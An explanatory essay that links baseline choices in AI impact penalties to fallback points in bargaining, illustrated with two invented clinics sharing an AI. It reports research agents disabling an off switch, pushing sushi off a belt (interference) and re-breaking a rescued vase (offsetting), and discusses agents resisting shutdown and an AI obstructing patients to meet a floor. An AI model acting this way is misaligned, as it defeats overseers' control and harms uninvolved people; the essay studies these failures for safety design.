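# Baselines in AI impact measures and disagreement points in bargaining

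## Impact penalties, disagreement points and the choice they share

An impact measure is a method for discouraging an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. The designer picks a reference state of the world, called the baseline, and subtracts an impact penalty from the system's reward. The penalty grows with the distance between the actual world and the baseline. Researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2017, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

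Bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash founded in 1950, also has a reference point, called the disagreement point. It is the list of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement, and each party's payoff in that list is its fallback. Fallbacks matter for AI design when a single system acts for several people or organisations. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) call these the system's principals, such as a team that controls office software, a family that household robots answer to, or several companies or nations that share a security system. An obvious promise to make to the principals is that none of them will end up with less than its fallback. Economists call this no-worse-off guarantee individual rationality.

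"Less than its fallback" and "far from the baseline" are undefined until someone specifies which world to compare with. It could be the world on the day the AI went into service, the world as it would be today without the AI, or the world that would follow if the AI stopped now. Researchers have tried each of these in impact measures and found how each fails. Nobody seems to have asked whether those findings also hold for fallbacks, so any conclusion about guarantees drawn from work on penalties is an inference and needs checking case by case.

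### The penalised reward

Designers usually reward an agent for its task and leave the rest of the world out of the reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of the side effects that can result. In the first, an agent must get from A to B as fast as it can, and by default it breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent must make an omelette, and by default it breaks some eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but the designer objects only to breaking the vase. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

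So Krakovna and colleagues put a price on change instead. At each time step *t* the agent receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

or, in short, *r* − *β*·*d*(state; baseline). The first term is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The function *d* measures how far the resulting state lies from the baseline state *s*′ at the same moment, and *β* sets the exchange rate between reward and deviation. Suppose the detour round the vase costs 1 point of reward, the omelette earns 20, and a broken vase and broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1. Then any *β* between 1 and 20 gives the behaviour the designer wants. Below 1 the vase goes, and above 20 nobody gets an omelette.

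Finding a *β* in the right range is difficult outside a toy environment. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever did best on a score that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Designers have no such score in realistic environments, and if they did, they could use it as the reward without an impact penalty.

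The usual defence of penalising change is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large departure from the present state is a rough sign of harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give this defence in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, but add that some impact is neutral and some is good.

### Three baselines

Researchers have compared three baselines for impact measures, so the choice is wider than fixing the baseline at the start or recomputing it as events unfold.

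- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was on the day of deployment, *s*₀, for ever after.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the AI done nothing since deployment.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the AI done nothing instead of its latest action.

The inaction baseline does not fit clearly into the two-way framing. Its state changes at every step, because the world would have gone on changing without the AI, but it branches off from real history only once, at deployment. The stepwise baseline branches off again at every step, so it includes the effects of everything the AI did before its latest action. A one-step comparison can miss delayed harm, so users of the stepwise baseline add inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the AI did nothing from then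 on.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues model it as an agent that is present and always chooses a null action. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier imagined a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an idle agent can still affect its surroundings by being there.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list the same three baselines under other names and note that they require different kinds of reasoning. Working out how the world would look if the agent had never acted requires counterfactual reasoning about the past, while working out what happens if it stops now requires ordinary causal prediction. Using the starting state as the baseline requires only a good record of that state.

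Each baseline has a characteristic fault. A starting-state baseline lets the agent gain by interference, which means preventing changes it did not cause. An inaction baseline lets it gain by offsetting, which means undoing the effects of its own earlier actions. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, even when undoing an effect would be right. Researchers have nonetheless moved towards the stepwise baseline. Lindner and colleagues found in 2021 that recent work mainly used the inaction and stepwise baselines, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers all three and chooses the stepwise one.

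### The disagreement point

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains the standard bargaining model using a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. The bargaining problem is the pair (*S*, *d*), where *S* is the set of payoff pairs that the possible agreements would give the two sides, and *d* is the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement. Reaching a point in *S* requires everyone's consent, but any single party can bring about *d* by walking away.

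Since anyone can walk away, no party has a reason to accept less than its own entry in *d*. That is individual rationality written as a formula: *x*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ for every party *i*. Usually a great many agreements pass this test. The Nash solution picks out the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, which for two parties is

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂).

Nash derived the rule from four conditions, and no other rule meets all four. No available alternative would help one party without hurting the other. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Changing the scale on which a payoff is measured doesn't change the agreement. If some options are removed but the chosen agreement remains available, the parties still choose it. In the accession talks, suppose a tariff *t* between 0 and 1 is worth 1 − *t* to the Union and *t* to the candidate, and failure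 is worth nothing to either. The rule then gives a tariff of one half. If the candidate is risk-averse, with a payoff of √*t*, the tariff drops to one third.

The model also requires at least one agreement that everybody prefers to *d*. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats fairness between groups in machine learning as a bargaining problem, with the performance of a baseline predictor as the disagreement point. When every available predictor harms at least one group relative to that baseline, no such agreement exists and the problem is degenerate.

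When an AI has several principals, efficiency alone does not make a policy acceptable to all of them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be improved for one principal without making another worse off. He points out that a policy of serving one principal and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, but that no two nations would agree to it. An acceptable policy must also give each side more than its fallback, which is what it could get on its own.

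A guarantee that nobody will be worse off than their fallback has to specify when it is checked, even if everybody agrees on the fallbacks. Critch and Russell describe Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake that none of them has seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 27, which is better than the 20 from an even split. If each has a fallback of, say, 10, the plan meets the guarantee in expectation when they agree to it, but breaks it once the colour is known, because one of them gets nothing.

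### Two clinics

Two invented clinics, Ash and Birch, illustrate the choice of fallback. They share an AI that books appointments, orders supplies and moves staff between them. Points measure how well each clinic does in a year, and the clinics can transfer them to each other, for instance by paying money.

Each clinic stood at 10 when the AI was deployed in year 0. Ash's district is losing people and Birch's is growing, so without the AI their values would have diverged. A clinic's no-AI value is what it would have now if nobody had ever deployed the AI. Both clinics have come to rely on the AI, Birch far more heavily because it let its booking clerks go early on. A clinic's exit value is what it would get by leaving the AI now, in an orderly way, after having relied on it.

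| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, no-AI value | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Ash, exit value | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Birch, no-AI value | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Birch, exit value | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In year 3 the AI makes 30 points available to the two clinics together, or 19 if the year is a bad one.

With transferable points the Nash solution reduces to simple arithmetic. Call the total *T*, so that the surplus over the fallbacks is *T* − *d*(Ash) − *d*(Birch). If Ash gains *g*, Birch gains the surplus minus *g*, and the product of the two gains is largest when *g* is exactly half the surplus. Each clinic gets its fallback plus half the surplus. For an ordinary year 3 that gives:

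| Source of the fallbacks | Fallbacks (Ash, Birch) | Surplus | Split (Ash, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10, 10 | 10 | 15, 15 |
| No-AI values | 6, 12 | 12 | 12, 18 |
| Exit values | 5, 3 | 22 | 16, 14 |

The clinics, the AI, the year and the bargaining rule are the same in every row, yet up to four points shift from one clinic to the other. Ash's managers will argue for exit values and Birch's for no-AI values, and each side can describe its preferred values as "what we would have otherwise".

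Ash's share equals (*T* + *d*(Ash) − *d*(Birch)) / 2, so the fallbacks affect the split only through the gap between them. The level of each fallback sets the minimum that clinic can receive under the guarantee. If the fallbacks are exit values, Birch's minimum is 3 points, a quarter of what it would have had without the AI.

### Matching baselines to fallbacks

Each row of that table matches one of the three baselines. The starting-state baseline matches the frozen fallback, which stays at its year-0 figure whatever happens. The inaction baseline matches the no-AI value. The stepwise inaction baseline matches the exit value, because both start from the world as the AI has already changed it.

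But a baseline is a state of the world and a fallback is a payoff, so matching them requires a way to value states. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the no-AI value, which it calls the "baseline value", as the expected value of the course the world takes if nobody deploys the agent. It counts an agent as harmful if the agent delivers less than this. In the paper's small grid world, where people keep improving things by their own efforts, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from holding the starting state still for ever and about 3.7 from the continuing improvement. An agent that delivered 5 in that world would satisfy a guarantee of 4.1 based on the frozen starting state, but would leave people well below where they would have been without it. Birch faces a milder version of this problem in year 3, when a promise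 of 10 points falls short of the 12 Birch would have had.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) contains the nearest published parallel to the gap between no-AI values and exit values. Mohseni models humanity and AI as two parties to a bargain and distinguishes what people had before AI, *b*, from what they get if bargaining fails, (1 − *δ*)*b*. Here *δ* is the fraction of *b* they then lose, either by fighting or because the AI outcompetes them for land, energy and materials. Because bargaining guarantees people only (1 − *δ*)*b*, both sides can accept a bargain that leaves people worse off than they were before AI existed, even with no fighting or waste. In Mohseni's notation, Birch in year 3 has a *δ* of three quarters.

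The parallel is limited, because Mohseni's AI bargains with the humans, whereas Birch's weakness comes from relying on a system that works for it. In both cases, though, "no worse off than if we broke up" can be a much weaker promise than "no worse off than if we had never met", and bargaining theory doesn't specify which of those two outcomes *d* should be.

The match is inexact in other places too. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI goes idle for everybody at once, whereas an exit value concerns one principal who leaves with some notice, perhaps while the AI goes on serving the other. Critch and Russell expect that parties who cannot agree on a shared system may build separate ones. Without this AI, then, Ash might well have bought a different one, and somebody has to decide whether that possibility counts when setting the no-AI value.

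The fallbacks also differ in how well anyone can know them, a distinction that Naiff and Goel draw for baselines. The clinics can look up their starting values. They can also forecast an exit value and test the forecast by leaving, though they would lose something by doing so. Birch's 12 is an estimate about a history that did not happen, so nobody will ever observe it, and it will probably become less reliable every year.

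### Floors and strategic principals

Two differences could stop a lesson about penalties from applying to guarantees. One is that a guarantee sets only a minimum, so a principal's gains can't break it, whereas an impact penalty may punish change in either direction. Many penalties take a list of things worth being able to do, compare the value of the baseline with the value of the actual state for each, and add up the differences. Relative reachability, defined by Krakovna and colleagues, averages the losses in how easily the agent can reach each possible state and ignores gains. Attainable utility, a related measure by Alexander Turner and others, counts both gains and losses. If Birch received 18 points against a no-AI value of 12, a measure that counts both, applied directly to the clinics' points, would register a deviation of 6, even though the guarantee had been more than met. So if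 an agent misbehaves because its penalty punishes improvement, that finding should not transfer to guarantees.

Losses-only measures have their own drawback, though. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled it, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone. Presumably disabling the switch kept more of the world within the agent's reach, which a losses-only measure doesn't penalize. Similarly, a no-worse-off guarantee doesn't limit what the AI or a favoured principal acquires above the floor. Two-sided penalties are an imperfect remedy because they also hinder desirable change.

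A floor also rules out trade-offs that a penalty allows. An agent with a large enough task reward will break the vase despite the penalty. If the AI could leave Birch below the floor whenever doing so produced enough for Ash, Birch would have no guarantee.

The other difference is that principals, unlike vases, know that a rule exists and can act on it. By the formula for Ash's share, Ash gains half a point for every point added to its own fallback or taken off Birch's. Suppose the clinics report their own no-AI values, which nobody can check directly. If Ash claims 10 instead of 6, the year-3 split moves from (12, 18) to (14, 16). Critch lists the incentive to exaggerate one's best alternative to an agreement, so that the other side concedes more, among the unsolved problems of shared AI. A principal can also strengthen its position without lying. With exit values as fallbacks, Birch could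 spend money rehiring clerks it does not need, just to make leaving look less painful. Critch and Russell leave such behaviour out of their model and say that it needs modelling in detail, because principals normally stay in the AI's environment and keep some control over the system after it starts work.

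## Sushi on a conveyor belt: interference under a starting-state baseline

Freezing both fallbacks at the year-0 figure of 10 would end most of this manoeuvring, because neither clinic can change that figure afterwards. The starting-state baseline has the same attraction for impact measures, but researchers have mostly given it up. Much of the case against it comes from a toy problem about sushi.

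### The experiment

A gridworld is a small grid of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In a 2018 paper, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues built one that represents a conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi sits on the belt, which moves one square to the right after every action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry human eats it, which is what the designer wants. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there without touching the dish, or it can step into the dish's square on the way and push the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

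The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every state and updates it after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring at random less and less over the first 9,000 and then not at all. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs, using the tuned *β* for each penalty. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 means the agent took the sushi off the belt.

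An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and usually didn't. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, and close to 1 with either of the other baselines. With the starting-state baseline, a penalty meant to make the agent safer therefore made it do worse than it did with no penalty. Tuning *β* could not help, because the two routes earn the same task reward, so even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent takes.

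The penalty gives the agent an incentive to take the sushi off the belt because it counts lost possibilities regardless of who caused the loss. At the start, the agent can reach many states in which the dish still exists, but it can reach none of them once the human has eaten the sushi. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, many of those states remain reachable and the penalty is smaller. Under an inaction baseline, the human also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the meal adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

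One penalty, unreachability, did not cause interference. It measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. The belt never runs backwards, so the agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 on both routes. It therefore has no effect on which route the agent prefers. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the revised paper, concedes that this measure avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". On AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Victoria Krakovna called the result an artefact of the gridworld and said she would have expected the measure to encourage interference.

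Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reached the same conclusion about the baseline in a separate test. In *Conservative Agency*, they ran seven agents in a gridworld where a pallet moves towards a human and the agent can block it. Only the agent with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. They point out that such a baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. Naiff and Goel drop this baseline from their review because of the "level of stagnation" it implies.

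### A definition of interference

Krakovna told AXRP that other researchers often misread the sushi example, which was one reason to define interference precisely. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, did so using a bonus instead of a penalty. After its current task, the agent may have to do another, unknown task in the same environment, so they reward it for remaining able to. If future task *i* has probability *F*(*i*), and the agent would need *N*ᵢ steps to complete it from where it is now, the task adds an amount proportional to

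*F*(*i*) · *γ*^*N*ᵢ

to the bonus. Here *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. A task that has become impossible adds nothing.

To test for interference, set the reward for the current task to zero and leave only the bonus. Let *π*′ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let *W*(*π*) be the total discounted bonus from following a policy *π* from the start. There is an interference incentive if some policy *π* exists for which

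*W*(*π*) > *W*(*π*′).

In other words, an agent with no job to do should have nothing to gain by acting.

Their smallest example has two states, *x*₀ and *x*₁, which one can read as "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". Action *a* leads from *x*₀ to *x*₁, and there is no way back. Action *b* keeps the agent in *x*₀. The baseline policy always chooses *a*, and the future task will be to reach one of the two states. Leaving out the first step, which earns the same either way, and a common scaling factor, the two policies earn:

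- *γ* · *F*(1) for letting the dish go
- *γ* · (*F*(0) + *γ* · *F*(1)) for holding it back

The agent gets more reward by holding the dish back whenever *F*(0) > (1 − *γ*) · *F*(1). With *γ* at 0.99, it is enough for the task that needs the dish to have a probability of just under 1%. The agent loses very little by waiting a step before letting the dish go, but it can't get the dish back once it has been eaten.

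Krakovna and colleagues fix this by giving the agent credit only for what would have been possible by default. They add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents attempt each future task, and the task's value, *γ*^max(*N*ᵢ, *N*′ᵢ), depends on the slower of the two. A task is then never worth more than it is to the reference agent, and an agent that follows the baseline policy gets exactly that value. So in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, no policy beats the baseline policy and the interference incentive disappears. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in *x*₁ and can never complete the task that needs the dish. Holding the dish back now earns *γ*² · *F*(1), which is less than letting it go.

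They then returned to the sushi gridworld and lengthened the route an agent must take to interfere. With exact calculations, an agent without a reference agent took the longer route and interfered once per episode, while an agent with one never interfered. Agents that estimated the bonus with a small neural network averaged, over 50 runs, 0.64 interferences per episode without a reference agent and 0.05 with one. Adding the reference agent did not change the rate of side effects in the other gridworlds.

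These runs compare a bonus that has an inaction baseline with one that has no baseline, but the bonus without a baseline creates the same incentive as a starting-state baseline. In a deterministic world, anything the agent can reach later it could also have reached from the start. If the measure ignores how long getting there takes, the loss since the start is therefore a constant minus what the agent can reach now, so minimising that loss maximises what the agent can reach.

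The result does not cover environments with randomness. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a human who enters a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the human on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the other nine. Comparing its behaviour with an average of the ten cases gets both wrong. Its behaviour has to be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which can be replayed from the random seed in a simulator but not in the real world. Krakovna said on AXRP that she did not regard the definition as the final answer. She also warned that a more capable agent that still has an interference incentive might take control of its surroundings to keep them stable.

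### Frozen floors for the two clinics

Again, we can only infer whether a frozen floor would cause a shared AI to interfere. One test, suggested by the 2020 definition, is whether an AI with no other tasks could honour the guarantee by doing nothing from the start. With floors at the no-AI values it could, because in year 3 Ash would have the promised 6 and Birch the promised 12. With both floors frozen at 10, Ash would be 4 points short if the AI did nothing, so the AI would have to act on a change it did not cause.

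It could take points from Birch, or it could slow Ash's decline directly, for example by booking Ash's patients into long courses of follow-up appointments or delaying the transfer of their records when they want to move to another clinic. Slowing the decline directly is the closest equivalent to taking the sushi off the belt. It would leave the patients worse off, and no floor protects them because they are not principals.

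The AI resembles the sushi agent only partly, because a floor affects its choices only when a principal might fall below it. In an ordinary year 3, Ash gets 15, so the AI has no reason to hold on to anybody's patients. An impact penalty applies even when nobody is near a minimum, as when the sushi agent interfered.

Compared with no-AI fallbacks, though, frozen ones move 3 points from Birch to Ash even in good years, because the starting-state baseline leaves out both Birch's growth and Ash's decline. If the AI produces 22 points, the frozen fallbacks give each clinic 11. Both clinics are above their floors, and together they have 4 points more than they would have had without the AI, but Birch has 1 point less.

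A floor set at the no-AI value can bring back a smaller version of the problem if that value is an average. Suppose Ash's 6 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 8 if a local factory stays open and 4 if it closes. If the factory closes, a floor of 6 requires the AI to make up 2 points of a loss it did not cause. To avoid this, the clinics would have to set the floor after learning whether the factory closed. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues would have the agent compare itself with this particular visit by the human rather than the average visit.

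### Frozen floors as insurance

Ash's managers have a good reply to all this. In an impact measure, the baseline filters out changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline describes what happens by default and is not meant to indicate what should happen. A guarantee, by contrast, specifies what should happen. Clinics may well want protection from events that are nobody's fault, and they regularly buy it as insurance.

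The reply works for transfers between the clinics. Under the 2020 paper's definition, an action is interference only if the agent does it for some purpose other than its task, and the clinics can make protecting each other part of the task. The reply doesn't work for holding on to patients, who never agreed to insure Ash. Principals who want this insurance should therefore let the AI make up a loss with points but forbid it from obstructing other people to prevent the loss.

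The insurance is worth little unless the clinics don't know which of them will grow. A clinic that sees even odds in year 0 of being the growing one can expect a certain 15 points in an ordinary year 3 with frozen fallbacks, or a gamble between 18 and 12 with no-AI fallbacks, which also averages 15. If it is cautious and values *x* points at √*x*, the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 14.85, so freezing the fallbacks gains it about 0.15 points. That gain disappears once the clinic puts its chance of being the growing one above roughly 52.5%. If both clinics could already see in year 0 which district was shrinking, the frozen fallbacks provide no insurance and only transfer 3 points from Birch to Ash.

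A fixed floor is also a poor design for insurance within a group. *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (2026) restates Borch's mutuality principle, that it is efficient to pool risks so that each member's outcome depends on its own luck only through the group's total. Two clinics with equal shares would then get 15 points each when there are 30 and 9.5 each when there are 19. Promising each clinic 10 whatever the total would mean insuring them against a loss that hits both, which they can't do for each other. As *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) notes for extremely risk-averse people, if some possible state has less to share out, somebody has to consume less and is worse off. The clinics would need savings from earlier years or an outside insurer, and both would take points out of every good year.

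It is also unclear whether Birch would keep paying. Economists have studied this question in villages where households insure one another informally. A household's consumption there still moves with its own income, which full pooling would prevent. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, try to explain this by households' inability to bind themselves to stay in the arrangement. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (2014) states the condition that, after any history, neither party may prefer to be on its own from then on. This condition is easier to meet when the parties are patient. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that if people are patient enough, anything short of full insurance is inefficient in the long run.

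Patience probably wouldn't keep Birch in the deal. A patient household pays in its good years because it expects help in its bad ones, but Birch's growth looks like a trend, so Birch can expect to keep paying. Birch stays because its exit value is 3, far below even the floor of 10. If it had kept its booking clerks and could earn 12 alone, it would have good reason to leave a deal that paid 11. The insurance therefore holds only because the clinic that pays for it has become dependent on the AI.

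### Floors that add up to too much

In the bad year there are 19 points, but the frozen floors add up to 20. No division satisfies the guarantee, so the clinics need a rule for sharing the shortage. Economists call this a claims problem. According to *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026), any rule must hand out exactly what there is, give nobody a negative amount and give nobody more than their claim. *Historical claims problems* (2025) describes some of the standard rules. The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. The constrained equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, capped at their claim.

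With two claims of 10, both rules give each clinic 9.5. Ash ends up 3.5 points above its no-AI value and Birch 2.5 below, although together the clinics have one point more than they would have had without the AI. Using the no-AI values as floors would have caused no shortage, because they add up to 18 and 19 points are available. The Nash solution would then give Ash 6.5 and Birch 12.5.

No-AI floors can become infeasible too. If the total fell to 15, the proportional rule would give Ash 5 and Birch 10, and equal awards would give them 6 and 9, so the clinics would be wise to agree on a rule in year 0. But no-AI floors become infeasible only when the AI produces less than the clinics would have produced without it, which gives them grounds to question the AI itself, whereas frozen floors can become infeasible just because both districts are having a hard time.

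## A vase on a conveyor belt: offsetting under an inaction baseline

The no-AI floors of 6 and 12 correspond to the inaction baseline, which caused no interference in the sushi gridworld. But this baseline has its own fault, offsetting, which the same researchers built a second gridworld to show.

### The experiment

In the same 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase breaks at the end of the belt unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. The designer wants the agent to then leave the vase alone for the rest of the 20-step episode. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

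With an impact penalty and an inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and then put the vase back to break. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it at every step. As with the sushi, tuning *β* could not help, because the agent has no more reward to gain after collecting the 50.

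Whether an agent did this depended on how its penalty measured distance:

| Penalty, with an inaction baseline | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, both directions, discounted or not | Yes |
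| Attainable utility, losses only, discounted | Sometimes |
| Attainable utility, both directions, discounted | Yes |

In the discounted versions, a state counts as harder to reach the more steps it takes. An agent that has rescued the vase can still reach the state where the vase is broken, but it has to put the vase back and wait. If that takes five steps, the discounted unreachability penalty is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, for as long as the vase stays off the belt. The undiscounted penalty depends only on whether the agent can reach that state at all. It can, so there is no penalty and no incentive to offset. Measures that count change in both directions penalise the rescue even without discounting, because an agent with an intact vase can reach states that are out of reach in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues think the "sometimes" in the table is probably due to trouble in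 training rather than a virtue of the measure.

The starting-state baseline, which had failed with the sushi, worked well here because the vase was intact at the start. The stepwise baseline worked with every measure. It penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, when the agent earns the reward of 50, because from then on the comparison world also contains the rescued vase.

### Why the penalty works against the task

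Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to what designers leave out of the reward. A designer rewards the event that marks success, such as lifting the vase, but wants it for its consequence, which is that the vase stays whole. Outside simple tasks, nobody can list every such consequence, so the agent gets no reward for most of them and is penalized for them as deviations from the baseline. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths where it would have been had the AI done nothing.

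In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent pursue those states whatever the side effects. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem, partly because some of it is desirable, as when a robot closes a door it has opened.

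Undoing an old change can be worse than undoing a recent one because, as Naiff and Goel point out, people may have made decisions that depend on the older change. Birch, for example, let its booking clerks go because the AI did their work. A two-sided penalty with an inaction baseline would give the shared AI a reason to return the bookings to the clerks, even though they no longer work there.

### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

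An AI that uses this baseline, or a clinic that relies on a no-AI floor, has to work out what the world would be like without the AI. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the world in which nobody manages to switch the AI on. The moral philosopher David Gauthier makes a similar comparison for people, using a person's absence as the baseline.

If the AI were certain to be on, the probability of anything "given that it is off" would be undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through *X*. One of their penalties is

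*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V*_*w* | *X*) − *P*(*V*_*w* | not *X*)|

where *V*_*w* is a list of facts about a possible world *w*. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list.

They concede in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the comparison world would contain the AI after all. Arbital describes a related problem, which it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its absence would have changed almost nothing, even if together they change a great deal.

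The same thing could happen with a guarantee. Suppose the clinics used two such AIs, which together left Birch with 8 points in year 3. Birch would still have had 8 if either AI alone were absent, so each would meet a floor based on its own absence, even though Birch would have had 12 with neither. The no-AI value therefore has to exclude all the systems the agreement covers at once.

Chaos makes the comparison even harder. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. The effect is enormous, but they don't want to count it, because many trivial things could have swung such an election. They look for changes that someone could have predicted, and they describe the world with a coarse list of facts. The list might include the air pressure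 in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions of other variables, but not the position of every atom.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a practical version in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a test environment built on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Some levels also contain a cell that creates new life at random. One extra live cell can change the whole board, so comparing a single pair of boards would make almost any action look like a disaster.

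Instead, they let the board run for 1,000 steps after the end of an episode and record how often each kind of cell occupies each square. They do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The deviation is the earth-mover distance between the two records, roughly the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. A patch of cells that flickers at random in both versions adds little to the deviation, while a stable pattern that the agent destroyed shows up clearly.

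Even so, two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 steps. Wainwright and Eckersley intended the method for testing agents and warned against also training on it.

The clinics cannot use this method directly. They cannot rerun year 0, and averaging over a long period works only in a world that keeps returning to similar states, but Ash's district is in steady decline. The closest substitute would be a group of similar clinics that never adopted an AI, if the two clinics could find enough of them.

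A formula agreed in advance may be more practical. In 2018, Australia changed how it shares goods and services tax revenue among its states. The Commonwealth Grants Commission's *2018 GST distribution legislation* explains that Parliament also guaranteed that no state would receive less over the transition than it would have under the old rules. Officials can calculate this counterfactual by applying the old rules to current figures. Similarly, Ash and Birch could agree in year 0 that each clinic's no-AI value will be 10 points, adjusted for its district's population. The formula would miss much of what might have happened without the AI, but neither clinic could change the result much through its own claims.

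### What a floor counts

Suppose the clinics do settle on no-AI values. An AI that has to treat those values as floors still has no reason to behave like the agent with the vase. A floor only rules out losses, so cutting Birch from 18 points back to 12 would not help the AI meet it, whereas a two-sided penalty would reward the cut.

However, a measure that counts only losses can still lead to offsetting, as when the agent put the vase back under relative reachability with discounting. This measure adds up losses state by state, and a gain in one state never cancels a loss in another. Rescuing the vase made the broken-vase states slower to reach, which counted as a loss even though the task was to rescue the vase.

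A guarantee written as a list of separate promises could fail in the same way. Suppose one promise is that Birch will have at least as many appointments a year as it would have had without the AI. The AI then sends out vaccination reminders, and fewer people fall ill. Birch is better off, but its appointments have dropped below the promised number, so the AI has a reason to call in patients who don't need to be seen. A single floor on Birch's overall value avoids this, although somebody has to decide how much an appointment is worth compared with everything else.

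With that condition, the finding about offsetting does not apply to guarantees, because a floor on overall value doesn't give an AI a motive to undo its own good work, as an impact penalty can. But the floor doesn't forbid undoing that work either, so Birch's gains are safe only as long as nobody else has a motive to take them.

### Principals held at the floor

The company that operates the AI may well have one. In an ordinary year 3 it could pay Ash 6 points and Birch 12, keep the remaining 12 of the 30 for itself, and meet the guarantee exactly. The clinics would end up as if the AI had undone everything it achieved for them. The operator would be doing this for profit, not to get closer to a baseline, so a better baseline would not stop it.

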